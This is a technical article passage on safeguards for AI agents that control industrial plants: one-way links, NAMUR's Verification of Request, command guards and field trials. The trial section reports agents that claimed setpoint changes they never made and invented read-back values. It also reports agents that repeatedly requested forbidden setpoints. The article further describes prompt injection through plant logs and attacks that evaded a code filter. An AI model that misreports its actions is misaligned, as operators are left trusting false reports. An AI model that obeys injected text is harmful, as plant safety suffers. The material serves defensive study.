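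The diode also blocks ordinary requests for data. A Modbus read needs a request and a response, so software on the plant's side has to make the requests and send the responses out. The sender gets no notice when a message is lost, which makes timestamps on the receiving side even more important. A supplier also cannot use the link for remote repairs. If a plant installs a separate connection for repairs, that connection bypasses the diode, and the assistant is then only as isolated as that connection allows.

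### Asking for a change without making it

Some plants want outside software to optimise the process without giving it direct access to the controllers. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, designed the NAMUR Open Architecture for this. The architecture leaves the existing control system in place and adds a separate area for monitoring and optimisation. A security gateway sends data out of the control system. NAMUR's announcement, *NE 177 is newly published* (2021), describes this flow as one-way. Requests for changes must enter by a separate route called Verification of Request.

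In NAMUR's list of current documents, which has entries up to March 2026, the overall concept (NE 175) is dated July 2020, the security zones and gateway (NE 177) April 2021, the information model (NE 176) June 2021, and Verification of Request (NE 178) March 2025. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* also mentions an NE 179 on servers that aggregate data, which is not on NAMUR's list.

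Suppose an outside assistant wants the invented vessel to be 4 °C warmer. In the system that Zhao and colleagues built to follow NE 178, its request would go through six steps:

1. Authentication and authorisation: the system checks the assistant's credentials and whether its role allows this kind of request.
2. Request verification: it checks that the request is complete and properly formed.
3. Mapping: it translates "vessel temperature" into the setpoint's actual address, which the assistant does not need to know.
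4. Propagation: it holds the request in a queue, ordered by priority.
5. Acceptance: it checks that the plant is ready, for example that a required person is present.
6. Mapping verification: it calculates the new setpoint, 84 °C, and checks it against the permitted range.

Software on the plant's side writes the number only after the request passes every previous step. If the request fails at any step, the system drops it and reports the result to the requester. If a request involves several changes, the system makes all of them or none.

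Zhao and colleagues tested their system on a laboratory plant with one valid case and seven invalid ones. The system carried out the valid request, which set a stirrer to 700 revolutions per minute, and made no change in the other seven cases. These included an unknown user, an operator without the necessary permission, a value outside the allowed range and an empty queue. The result shows that each check works on an example its designers chose, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle unexpected requests. Operators triggered the requests by hand because the cloud software that would normally send them was not yet in place. Zhao and colleagues say industry has not yet fully put NE 178's mechanism into practice.

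In their design, an optimisation program that runs on the same device as the checks skips the first step. It is assumed to be trustworthy because only the system's manager can install it there. That is reasonable for a fixed program, but less so for a language-model agent, which can behave differently after reading a new document without being reinstalled.

Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, applied an earlier draft of NE 178 to a water tank. Outside applications could read the tank's data but not change it, and could make only two requests, to open or close the inlet valve. Before closing the valve, the system checked the current water level and refused if it was below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels. A direct write would have closed the valve without this check, even if the water level had fallen since the application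 made its decision.

Verification of Request does not necessarily involve human approval. Pakala and Diedrich report that the draft called for plants to automate the acceptance step and avoid human involvement. If acceptance is fully automated, an assistant connected to it is write-capable. Its path is much narrower than direct access to the controller, but the plant depends on the quality of the rules in that path.

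### How a read-only tool gains effect

An assistant can also affect the plant without any of these measures failing, most simply by running on the computer of an engineer who is already logged in. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an article in the trade magazine Manufacturing Business Technology, points out that such an agent inherits the engineer's access. In one hypothetical example, an engineer asks an agent to speed up his laptop, and it deletes large, apparently unused files. Some of them are archived production records on a shared drive that he reached through a remote session. The system permits the deletion because the engineer has the right to delete them.

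Ordinary network security can block an AI tool that needs a new connection, but it may not stop an agent that uses one the plant has already approved. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that plants that follow the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should have little to fear from AI embedded in their equipment. These standards divide a network into zones and allow only explicitly permitted communication between them, so an embedded tool cannot contact an outside server without permission. Manufacturing Business Technology says that perimeter defences cannot stop an agent in a session that is already authorised, as when the agent runs on an engineer's laptop.

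Such an agent needs its own account, with only the rights its task requires. CISA and its partners also recommend that logs identify an AI separately from people and machines. Otherwise, a setpoint the agent changed appears in the log as the engineer's work, and the next shift may ask the wrong person about the change.

Another automatic system can also act on an assistant's output, as with the bearing forecast that stops a machine. The connection may be added long after the plant has approved the assistant. Suppose an assistant estimates the example vessel's heat loss each night and saves the figure in a table. A year later, someone sets up the production planning software to read that table and send the next day's setpoint to the controller. The assistant's permissions haven't changed, but its errors now affect the heater. A review of the assistant alone would miss this, so it makes sense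 that the agencies want plants to list both the AI and the components that rely on it.

People can carry an assistant's output across any boundary, including a data diode. An engineer may load a control program that an assistant wrote, or a technician may close a valve because an AI-written work order says so. The output may also contain more than it appears to. In the *Food Engineering* article, a manager at Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions describes an AI assistant, still in development, that will draw symbols for operator screens with alarm levels and actions built in. An engineer who checks only whether a new symbol looks right could install a wrong alarm level or a button that sends a wrong command. Anything an assistant writes for use in the plant needs the same review as a person's work.

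Finally, an update can add a function. CISA and its partners say that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and they expect future devices to include AI for modifying control. They advise plants to require suppliers, by contract, to give details of AI features, and to keep control over whether those features are on.

An update to the assistant can change its prompt and tool list, but it can't change an account's rights on a separate server or reverse a one-way link. After each update, a plant can check the account's rights by using the assistant's account to attempt a harmless write on a test system and confirming that the server refuses it.

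### Misleading text in the agent's inputs

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. An agent may therefore treat a sentence in a maintenance log, a supplier's manual or an email as if its user had written it. Deliberately placing such text to influence an agent is called prompt injection, which the agencies list among the security risks specific to AI. This can also happen by accident, for example if an agent reads an old journal note that says "keep the vessel at 90 °C until further notice" but applied to a cleaning job that ended months ago.

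A one-way link doesn't prevent this, because the misleading text travels outward with the rest of the plant's data, but it does limit the consequences. A read-only assistant that mistakes the old note for a current one can only recommend 90 °C, while an agent with write access, or one running in an engineer's session, may enter it. An assistant with no route to the controllers can still do damage if it can send messages, because misleading text could lead it to pass on network diagrams or other plant documents that would help an attacker.

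Filtering suspicious text can reduce the risk, but the filter has to recognise every harmful phrasing, including ordinary sentences that are merely out of date. Restricting permissions works regardless of the text. Verification of Request would stop only some harmful requests. It would reject a misled agent's request for 180 °C because the value is out of range. But a request for 90 °C, if within the permitted range, could pass all six steps because the agent's credentials are genuine and no step checks the reason for the change.

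## How an AI's commands are checked before they reach the plant

When an AI can make many changes a day, the plant has to limit how fast and how far those changes go, as well as check who sent each request and whether its value is in range. A command guard can enforce these limits because it is fixed software outside the AI model, so any misleading text that changes the AI's requests can't change the guard's rules.

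### The checks in order

The guard that Joo and Kim used at the Korean air-drying plant first checks whether the requested setpoint is on the list allowed for that run. It then checks whether the value is in the permitted range and whether a person has recently written to the plant. Finally, it applies the plant software's own rules for automated changes: absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits on change, and a waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the guard writes the value and reads it back. It logs both accepted and refused commands.

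Suppose the invented vessel has a similar guard. Let s be the present setpoint, r the requested one and b the last one a person chose, all in °C. Let C be the total size of the AI's changes in the past hour, and let tₚ and tₐ be the minutes since a person and the AI last changed the setpoint. If the tag is on the list, the guard accepts the command when all of these hold:

$$70\le r\le 90,\quad t_p\ge 30,\quad |r-s|\le 2,\quad C+|r-s|\le 4,\quad |r-b|\le 6,\quad t_a\ge 10$$

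| Check | Rule on the invented vessel | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tag | Only this vessel's setpoint | The agent names another vessel's setpoint | A wrong value for the right vessel |
| Range | 70 to 90 °C | A request for 180 °C | 88 °C when 80 °C is right |
| Recent human change | None for 30 minutes after a person's change | The agent reverses what an operator has just done | A conflict with work that involves no write, such as draining the tank by hand |
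| Step size | At most 2 °C at once | A jump from 80 to 88 °C | Small steps in the wrong direction |
| Hourly limit | At most 4 °C of change in an hour | A quick series of small steps | A slow drift over a shift |
| Cumulative limit | At most 6 °C from the last human setting | A slow drift over a shift | An error smaller than 6 °C |
| Waiting time | 10 minutes between changes | A repeated increase because the thermometer hasn't moved yet | Effects that take longer than 10 minutes to appear |

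Suppose an agent tries to raise a vessel's temperature setpoint from 80 to 88 °C at 08:00, several hours after the last change. The guard rejects 88 °C because the step is too large, so the agent requests 82 °C, which the guard accepts. A request for 84 °C at 08:05 is too soon, but the same request succeeds at 08:10. At 08:20 the guard rejects 86 °C because the agent has already used its hourly allowance of 4 °C. It accepts 86 °C at 09:05, when the first change is more than an hour old. At 09:15 it rejects 88 °C because of the cumulative limit, and only a person can then raise the setpoint further. Raising the setpoint by 6 °C has taken the agent more than an hour, which gives the operators time to notice.

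The range check did not affect this sequence. Its range has to be wide enough for every product the vessel makes, while the cumulative limit keeps the agent close to the setting a person chose for the current product.

The cumulative limit above measures the net distance from the human setting, so an agent that alternates between 80 and 82 °C twice an hour never reaches it. A limit on the total of all movements would stop this, but it would also stop an agent that makes small, useful corrections all day. The cumulative limit would also be weaker if the guard reset b to the current setpoint at every shift change, because the agent could then add another 6 °C each shift until it reached the end of the range.

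A correct rule can also fail if the setpoint changes between the check and the write. If an operator lowers the setpoint from 80 to 76 °C just after the guard has approved a change to 82 °C, a permitted step of 2 °C becomes a jump of 6 °C. To prevent this, the control software has to carry out the check and the write as a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

A guard also cannot stop commands that do not pass through it. In one of the four real incidents that Joo and Kim turned into test questions, a sweep of setpoint changes came from outside the server that hosts the assistant, so a guard on that server could not have refused them.

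### After the write

Reading the value back shows that the controller has stored the right number, but not that the heater has responded. The reading is also sometimes out of date.

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, recorded such problems when they connected a language-model agent to a laboratory coating machine. The machine's software reports success as soon as it accepts a request, even though an interlock may still block it. It accepted one malformed command for a power supply and then discarded it without a log entry, so the sender would have believed the supply was on. In the first run, the supplies were delivering 0 volts but the displayed power readings were stale, and the agent couldn't tell from its data that the process had failed to start.

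Checking the device's state after every command remedies the first two problems, but the third needs a separate measurement. On the example vessel, the guard could compare the new setpoint with the heater's measured power and warn the operators if the power hasn't changed as expected.

If the connection drops before a write is confirmed, the controller may already have carried it out. Penkov and colleagues' software therefore repeats only read requests automatically after reconnecting. Before repeating a write, the sender has to check the machine's state, since a second command to toggle a valve would undo the first. Commands that state a final value, such as "set 82 °C", are safer because sending them twice has the same effect as sending them once. Repeating "raise by 2 °C" would add another 2 °C.

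### Fourteen runs on a test plant

Joo and Kim ran a guard of this kind live on a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Several research groups use the plant daily, and its drying unit, air handler and chiller are commercial machines, but it makes no product. The runs are therefore stronger evidence than a bench experiment but weaker than experience from a production site.

In eight of the 14 runs, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. It could change only the air handler's humidity setpoint, within a range of 3 to 7 per cent. In the other six runs, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C by changing the supply air temperature within a range of 15 to 21 °C. Any warming from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success.

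In the temperature task, raising the supply-air temperature by 1 °C warmed the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, with a time constant of about three hours. The guard limited the cumulative change in supply-air temperature to 3 °C, enough to warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C. The agent could therefore bring the chamber into the target band but not to the middle of it.

The trial software prompted the agent to continue every ten minutes. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, ran out of time, had five commands in a row refused, or triggered one of the plant's safety rules. The software then restored the original setpoint. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, did both tasks, while gpt-5.6-sol, a closed frontier model, did only the dew-point task.

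All eight dew-point runs reached the band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command and stayed there until the run ended. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded, after 57 to 65 minutes. The two unsuccessful runs began with the chamber unusually warm after other researchers' daytime experiments. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes. Joo and Kim say that neither run shows whether the band was reachable.

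The guard rejected 25 of the 61 commands it received, or 41 per cent. Fifteen were for a setpoint the agent was not allowed to change, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step-size limit. Every setpoint change during the runs went through the guard.

Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change or by how much, so the agents had to learn the rules from refusals. The 41 per cent is therefore not the error rate of an agent that knows its limits. In one run, the agent asked to change the setpoint of the drying rotor, was refused, and ten seconds later raised the humidity setpoint, which it was allowed to change. A new employee with the same instructions might have done the same. Listing the permitted setpoint and its limits in the prompt would probably have prevented many of the refusals, but the trial did not test this.

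Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain every refusal, though. One temperature run ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept asking for more change after it had reached the cumulative limit. Of the 15 forbidden requests, 11 were for the chilled-water setpoint, which made engineering sense because the plant's own documentation advises adjusting it together with the supply-air temperature. Joo and Kim conclude that an agent will try every setpoint it knows to be connected to its goal. If they are right, teaching an agent more about a plant may mean the guard has to refuse more commands.

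The trial left three of the checks untested, because no agent asked for a value outside the permitted range or sent a command too soon after the last one, and no person changed anything on the plant during a run. A plant can test these checks by sending deliberately bad commands, as Zhao and colleagues did with their seven invalid requests.

The agents controlled the plant more reliably than they reported their own actions. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and it invented read-back values for four of them. It saw twice that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it blamed the plant.

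Joo and Kim also had two language models judge what share of the factual claims in each run lacked support in the data the agent had at the time. The share was 24 to 68 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 4 to 19 per cent for gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's values at every turn. One of the judges was gpt-5.6-sol, but the two judges' figures agreed closely from run to run. GLM-5.2 seemed to do better when each prompt included current readings and the agent was asked again after answering without using a tool. Its share was 31 to 38 per cent in two such runs, against 47 to 59 per cent in comparable runs without these measures.

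A guard can't stop the agent from reporting an action it never took, because the guard checks only commands. An operator who reads that the agent has lowered a setpoint may turn to something else while the vessel continues to heat. Operators therefore need to see the guard's log, and any message from the agent about its own actions should be checked against that log before it appears on the screen.

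### Recipes that passed every check

A command can obey every rule and still be wrong for the equipment's current state. Penkov and colleagues' laboratory trial at Zhejiang University is an example. Their machine makes X-ray mirrors by depositing alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each a few nanometres thick or less, in a vacuum chamber. The thickness of one pair of layers, called the period, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects. The target was 30 pairs, each 6.85 nanometres thick.

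The agent operated the valves and power supplies only by writing a recipe, a program that the machine then ran. An interface offered 17 tools in three tiers: 12 for reading, four for validating, uploading, starting and aborting recipes, and one for commanding devices directly. The agent's key covered the first two tiers. The control software checked each call against the key and applied the same interlocks as for human operators.

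Before the first run, Penkov and colleagues decided that a mirror would pass if its period was within 3 per cent of the period of a mirror made from a human-written recipe. They never made that comparison mirror, so they measured the difference from the target period instead. The first two mirrors were 20.5 and 19.6 per cent off target. The recipe had passed validation without a warning, the machine had completed every step without an alarm, and the agent's arithmetic was right. The error came from the laboratory's calibration record. Carbon was building up about 30 per cent faster than the record stated. After receiving the measurements, the agent corrected its deposition times, and the next two mirrors were 2.26 and 0.79 per cent off.

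Other mistakes passed the checks too. The machine completed a run on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and no sensor detects whether it is there. A base layer came out about a third too thin in all four mirrors. Before the runs began, a researcher found that the configuration file had swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves. The machine's emulator used the same file, so every recipe tested there had been correct according to the labels but wrong for the real machine.

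The same kind of error is possible on the hypothetical vessel. If the guard's tag list links this vessel's name to another vessel's address, the guard will compare each request with the right limits and then write it to the wrong vessel. Testing the guard with the same list won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to change a setpoint and check which vessel responds.

In the laboratory, independent measurements revealed errors that the software had missed. A quick thickness measurement revealed the bare holder on the same day, and X-ray measurements showed the wrong period the next day. The delay did little harm because a bad mirror can be thrown away, but operators of a plant that heats a reactive liquid can't wait until the next day to learn that its calibration was wrong.

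The trial covered only four mirrors of one design, and nobody deliberately tried to bypass the safety layer. Without the comparison mirror, the researchers couldn't separate the agent's errors from the effects of a new recipe format and new software. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, although he and his colleagues list 16 defects found during the work, many of them in that software.

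Another group did attack its own safeguards, according to Penkov and colleagues. It had built a system for AI-written control code on a trapped-ion experiment, a physics apparatus that holds charged atoms, and it ran 1,932 attack scripts against the system's filter. The group found that attackers could evade the part of the filter that inspects code without running it. In a separate test, the filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts. The approvals matter too, because operators will look for ways around a guard that refuses too much useful work.

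### Trying a command in simulation first

A plant can catch permitted commands that are wrong for its present state by predicting their effect before sending them. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault-recovery system with such a check. Monitoring software identifies the fault, and language-model agents choose a recovery plan and turn it into commands. The system then runs the commands on a digital twin, a simulation of the plant that uses its current data. Fixed rules check whether the simulated plant reaches an acceptable state without violating an interlock or a limit. Retries and the fallback work much as in Vyas and Mercangöz's two-heater experiment.

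All the evidence for this system comes from simulation. One simulated plant was a chemical reactor with three PID loops and three possible faults, and each AI model tested had ten runs per fault. GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The researchers chose these small models for speed and cost, so larger ones may do better. The hardest fault was a cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable setting in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections, but GPT-4o-mini did so in only four.

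In the reactor study, a run counted as a failure if it ended in the fallback, even if the plant kept operating. The weaker model's seven failures therefore measure how often it didn't produce an acceptable command, not how often it would have caused an accident.

The other simulated plant mixed liquids in four tanks. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The published totals, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, probably include ten runs without a fault. GPT-4o-mini always switched on every device that was needed, but it sometimes switched on others too, including the main pump when that pump was degraded. A check for missing steps alone would have approved these commands, so the guard also has to refuse any command to switch on a device that the chosen plan doesn't call for.

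Simulation takes time, and the reactor runs lasted 43 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the model. On the invented vessel, that would take about a sixth of the 5 minutes between the alarm and the trip. That delay is acceptable for a slow process but not for one that needs a response within milliseconds.

The twin can also be wrong. It can test a command only against faults engineers have modelled, and Vyas and colleagues assume it represents the plant well. If it relies on a thermometer that has drifted, it will start from the wrong temperature and may approve an increase it should reject.

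Vyas and Mercangöz's earlier experiment shows how results can differ between simulation and hardware. They tested their language-model controller on two real laboratory heaters and on a digital twin of them. A decision took 12 seconds on average with the twin and 34 seconds with the real heaters, where the longest took 73. The researchers could pause the simulated plant, but the real heaters kept changing temperature while the model was working, so its corrections often responded to a state that had already passed. On the real heaters, the model's average error was about 35 per cent larger than PID control's.

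In the same experiment, a language model asked to calculate a heater's temperature predicted a rise of about 3.7 °C between the 3rd and the 30th second. The correct solution of the equations gave about 0.5 °C. The simulation that checks a command should therefore be ordinary engineering software, not a language model.

### Google's move from advice to control

The best-known example of AI control in production began as a system that only gave advice. In 2016, Google announced that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40 per cent. The company had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. Operators reviewed the system's recommendations and carried them out by hand.

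Two years later, Google let the system change the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, trace the idea to the operators. They had learned useful practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Human approval may not last, because the people who do the approving can become the first to want it removed, even when the advice is good.

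The new system took a snapshot of the sensors every five minutes, predicted the effect of many combinations of actions, and sent the best combination to the data centre. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, two of which apply before a command takes effect. The AI discards actions when it has low confidence in its prediction, and every action is checked twice. The AI's own software checks it against limits set by the operators, then the data centre's local control system checks it against its own limits. The local check still works if the software in the cloud has a fault, but it won't help if both checks use the same wrong limit.

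As two further safeguards, software continuously monitors whether the AI is breaking a constraint, and the cloud and the site stay in constant contact. The other four deal with ending AI control: automatic failover to a neutral state, a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes, conventional rules as a backup, and a human override available at any time.

The reported saving grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. These are Google's own figures and compare energy per unit of cooling with a historical baseline, so other changes at the data centres may have contributed. Google kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local system refused a command, which would be a better measure of the need for the second check than the savings are.

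### From data centres to other buildings

Google and DeepMind later worked with Trane, a supplier of building systems, to test a similar system at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). Their comparison was more careful than the earlier one. The AI and Trane's conventional controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers left out the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

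The system had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would show afterwards. The first kind is like the fixed limits of a command guard, and the software could guarantee them. The second kind depends on a prediction, so the software allowed for uncertainty. Several neural networks each predicted the highest (or lowest) reading that would follow an action. For an upper limit u, the software kept the action only if

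$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the networks predict on average that a command will take the example vessel to 97 °C, with σ equal to 2 °C. If α is 2, the cautious estimate is 101 °C, and the software rejects the command because it would exceed the alarm limit of 100 °C. If the networks agreed more closely and σ were 1 °C, it would accept.

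Such a check depends on what the networks have learned. Luo and colleagues found that the predictions of networks trained on past operation often didn't depend on the proposed action at all. The records covered less than a year, and many of the conventional controller's choices never changed, so the networks could predict the readings well without learning what a different choice would do. An ordinary accuracy score didn't reveal the fault, so the researchers had to change one setting at a time and check whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. A plant that plans to use a predictive guard should run the same test, because the guard matters most when a command is unusual.

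The constraints were hard to write down. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but had never had to list every rule in a form software could use. Some combinations of rules left no permitted action, and others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. In one live test, the AI met the predicted constraints most of the time, at a rate similar to the conventional controller's. That rate is tolerable for constraints that keep a building comfortable, but would not be for one that keeps a vessel from reaching a damaging temperature.

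The building's own control system also checked each action and could modify it before passing it on. A drawback of modifying a command instead of refusing it is that the agent may not detect the change. If a guard changes a request for 95 °C to 90 °C, for example, the agent may continue to plan as though the setpoint were 95 °C. A guard that modifies commands therefore needs to report the value it wrote.

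The Trane results are narrower evidence than Google's name might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's own data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to the one used there. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect, but Google's 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

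Cooling is also a fairly forgiving process. Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of industrial control systems, reported in 2025 on its AI agents at Fadhili, a gas plant run by the Saudi oil company Aramco. A gas plant has much more serious hazards than cooling a data centre, so experience there could be more relevant to the process industries. But the reported benefits are the vendor's own figures, which are weaker evidence than a trial that publishes its method, refused commands and failures.

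## What goes wrong when an AI changes setpoints or control loops

Some harmful changes stay within all of a command guard's limits. Their effect depends on which part of the control loop the AI changed, because that determines whether the conventional controller can still correct some of the errors or none of them.

### Three kinds of write

| What the AI writes | What the conventional controller still corrects | What it no longer corrects |
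|---|---|---|
| A setpoint | Disturbances, such as cold liquid flowing in | A wrong target |
| The controller's mode or output | Nothing, while the loop is in manual | Any change in the process after the write |
| The controller's tuning or logic | Whatever the new gains or program can handle | Disturbances to which it now responds too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction |

A controller given a wrong setpoint still works normally. If an agent sets the example vessel to 88 °C instead of 80 °C and cold liquid then flows in, the PID controller raises the heater power until the vessel is back at 88 °C. The controller has no record of the temperature the product needs, so it keeps returning the vessel to the wrong one.

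A controller in manual mode stops calculating its output and holds the value it was given. Suppose the invented vessel needs 30 per cent heater power to stay at 80 °C, and 65 per cent while cold liquid is flowing in. During the inflow, an agent switches the loop to manual and sets the heater to 65 per cent, the right value at the time. When the inflow stops, a controller in automatic would cut the power to 30 per cent, but in manual the heater stays at 65 per cent and the vessel warms by about 1 °C a minute. The alarm sounds after 20 minutes and, without a trip, damage follows after 40. A guard that checks only setpoints would not detect the problem, because the setpoint is still 80 °C.

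The language model on Vyas and Mercangöz's rig wrote outputs, setting the power of the two heaters itself. In one failure, it gave both heaters the same power regardless of their temperatures, which overheated the one that was already hotter. Two ordinary PID loops would have given the hotter heater less power.

A tuning change can stay hidden for days. If an agent cuts the proportional gain on the example vessel from 5 to 0.5 while the temperature is exactly 80 °C, nothing happens, because the error is zero. Reading the gain back confirms the write, and the temperature looks normal. But the next time the vessel cools suddenly, the proportional response will be a tenth as strong as before.

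Good tuning also depends on operating conditions. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) compared several PID tunings on a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling them. The benefits of the best tuning did not carry over to feed flows 20 per cent above or below normal. An agent that retunes a loop for current conditions could therefore leave it badly tuned when conditions change, even if all its tests succeeded.

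New logic can change anything the controller does, so staff have to test how the program behaves as well as whether it runs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes two ways to test AI-written control programs. SemaPLC includes a test on a live controller with no plant attached, while PLCWorld connects the program to a simulated plant. A test without a plant that responds is unlikely to reveal an oscillating loop, because each swing depends on how the process reacted to the last one. Where AI updates control logic during operation, CISA and its partners advise using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to trigger human intervention.

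### False and misread measurements

A controller or an agent can respond correctly to a temperature reading that is wrong. Plants run for years with instruments that their operators know to distrust. Joo and Kim report that the dew-point sensor inside the chamber at the Korean test plant reads high, so nobody uses it for judgements, and that the relative-humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5 per cent, where the plant mostly operates. All these readings look equally valid in a list of tags, and an agent that uses the wrong one to control the chamber will bring it to the wrong condition.

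A false measurement can also spread through calculations. Joo and Kim's description of the plant contains 16 quantities that software calculates from measurements, and six of them depend on assumptions about two flow sensors. If one of those sensors is wrong, several calculated values may be wrong together. An agent that compares these values could find that they agree and become more confident in the error. The comparison is a useful check only if the values come from separate sensors.

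Misreading a true measurement has the same result, and better sensors don't prevent it. Vyas and colleagues tested fault recovery in a simulated mixing plant. In one scenario, a sensor was faulty but the liquid could still take its normal route. GPT-4o-mini often chose the bypass instead, and the part of the system that turned its plan into commands carried out the wrong plan correctly. Only six of the ten runs succeeded, and feedback from the checks fixed a third of the runs that needed correcting. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten, so a better model can avoid this error. A guard that only compares commands with the plan would have accepted GPT-4o-mini's commands, because they matched. Misleading text in a log can cause the same kind of mistake.

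### Impatience with a slow process

An agent can read the right sensor correctly and still do harm by not waiting. Take an invented storeroom. A heater with its own PID loop warms the air that enters the room, and an agent can change that loop's setpoint. The loop brings the incoming air to a new temperature within a minute or two, but the room follows slowly. When the setpoint rises by 1 °C, the room's temperature has risen after t minutes by

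$$y(t)=1-e^{-t/\tau}$$

The time constant τ is 180 minutes, roughly that of the Korean test chamber. The gain is 1, so the room eventually warms by as much as the setpoint rises. The room temperature completes 63 per cent of the change in 180 minutes and 95 per cent in 540.

The agent's goal is to warm the room by 1 °C. It first raises the setpoint by 1 °C, which is the right change. Then it checks the temperature every ten minutes and raises the setpoint by another 1 °C if the room hasn't reached the goal.

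| Minutes | Rise so far (°C) | What the agent does | Rise the room is heading for (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Adds 1 °C | 1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | Adds 1 °C | 2 |
| 20 | 0.16 | Adds 1 °C | 3 |
| 30 | 0.31 | Adds 1 °C | 4 |
| 40 | 0.51 | Adds 1 °C | 5 |
| 50 | 0.75 | Adds 1 °C | 6 |
| 60 | 1.04 | Stops | 6 |

The effects of the six steps add up, so the rise after an hour is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(1-e^{-10k/180}\right)\approx 1.04$$

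At this point the agent can truthfully report that it has reached its goal. But the setpoint is 6 °C above where it started, and if nobody lowers it, the room will have warmed by 2 °C after another 39 minutes and by 4 °C after nearly three hours. Removing five of the six steps at the end of the first hour would have kept the room close to the goal. The PID loop doesn't correct this because it controls the temperature of the incoming air, which is at its setpoint throughout.

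The limits on the example vessel's guard would not have prevented this. Every step is under 2 °C, the waits are ten minutes long, and the total reaches but does not exceed the cumulative limit of 6 °C. The hourly limit of 4 °C would have paused the agent after four steps for the rest of the hour, but the room would already have been heading for four times the intended rise. A guard's limits have to be based on the process it protects. Here, a cumulative limit of 1 °C would have stopped the agent after its first step, which was correct.

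A waiting rule could also work, but the wait would have to be very long. After 180 minutes the room has warmed by only 0.63 °C, and an agent that compares this with 1 °C will add a second step. After 540 minutes it would find a rise of 0.95 °C and could reasonably leave the setpoint alone, but nine hours between changes is impractical for most purposes. A better rule compares the measurement with the expected response. The formula predicts a rise of 0.05 °C after ten minutes, which is what the agent measures, so the first step is working and the guard can refuse another. This rule requires a fair estimate of the gain and the time constant, which an engineer can get by making one small change and recording the response.

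An AI agent that miscalculates the physics of a process is more likely to adjust it again too soon. In Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment, a language model overestimated how much a heater would warm, partly because it left out heat losses and took a single calculation step where the equations needed many small ones. An agent relying on such a forecast would mistake the normal response for a sign that its first change was too small, and make another. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may calculate better.

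A forecast can be correct but too short to show the harm a change will cause. Rosenthal's safety check simulates the column for 30 minutes under each change the agent proposes. He found that checking proposals one at a time this way can miss the first steps of a harmful sequence and catch only the later ones. In the invented storeroom, a 30-minute forecast made at the sixth step would predict a rise of 1.56 °C. If the limit were a rise of 3 °C, the check would approve a change that takes the room to 6 °C. The forecast has to run until the process has nearly settled, which takes at least nine hours in the storeroom.

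### Conflict with people and other controllers

When an AI agent changes setpoints, other controllers are usually correcting the process too. Rosenthal measured the harm this can cause by having a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, set purity targets for the column's top and bottom products every five minutes. A conventional method called model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to plan adjustments, then worked to meet these targets. Rosenthal also ran the predictive controller without the language model, so any difference came from the changing targets.

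When the column had to reach new targets away from normal conditions, adding the language model cut the accumulated error to at most about 36 per cent of the predictive controller's error alone. When the column only had to hold steady against a disturbance, adding the language model made the error about ten times larger. In a smaller test at normal conditions, adding it on top of PID controllers made the results worse for every disturbance. A likely reason is that the controllers were already correcting the disturbance, and the language model's new targets made them correct for something else as well.

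These results come from one simulated column and a single researcher. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, was also much worse at handling disturbances, although the size of the gap depended on the model. Rosenthal concludes that plants should use predictive control by default, and a language model with a safety check only where they need new targets.

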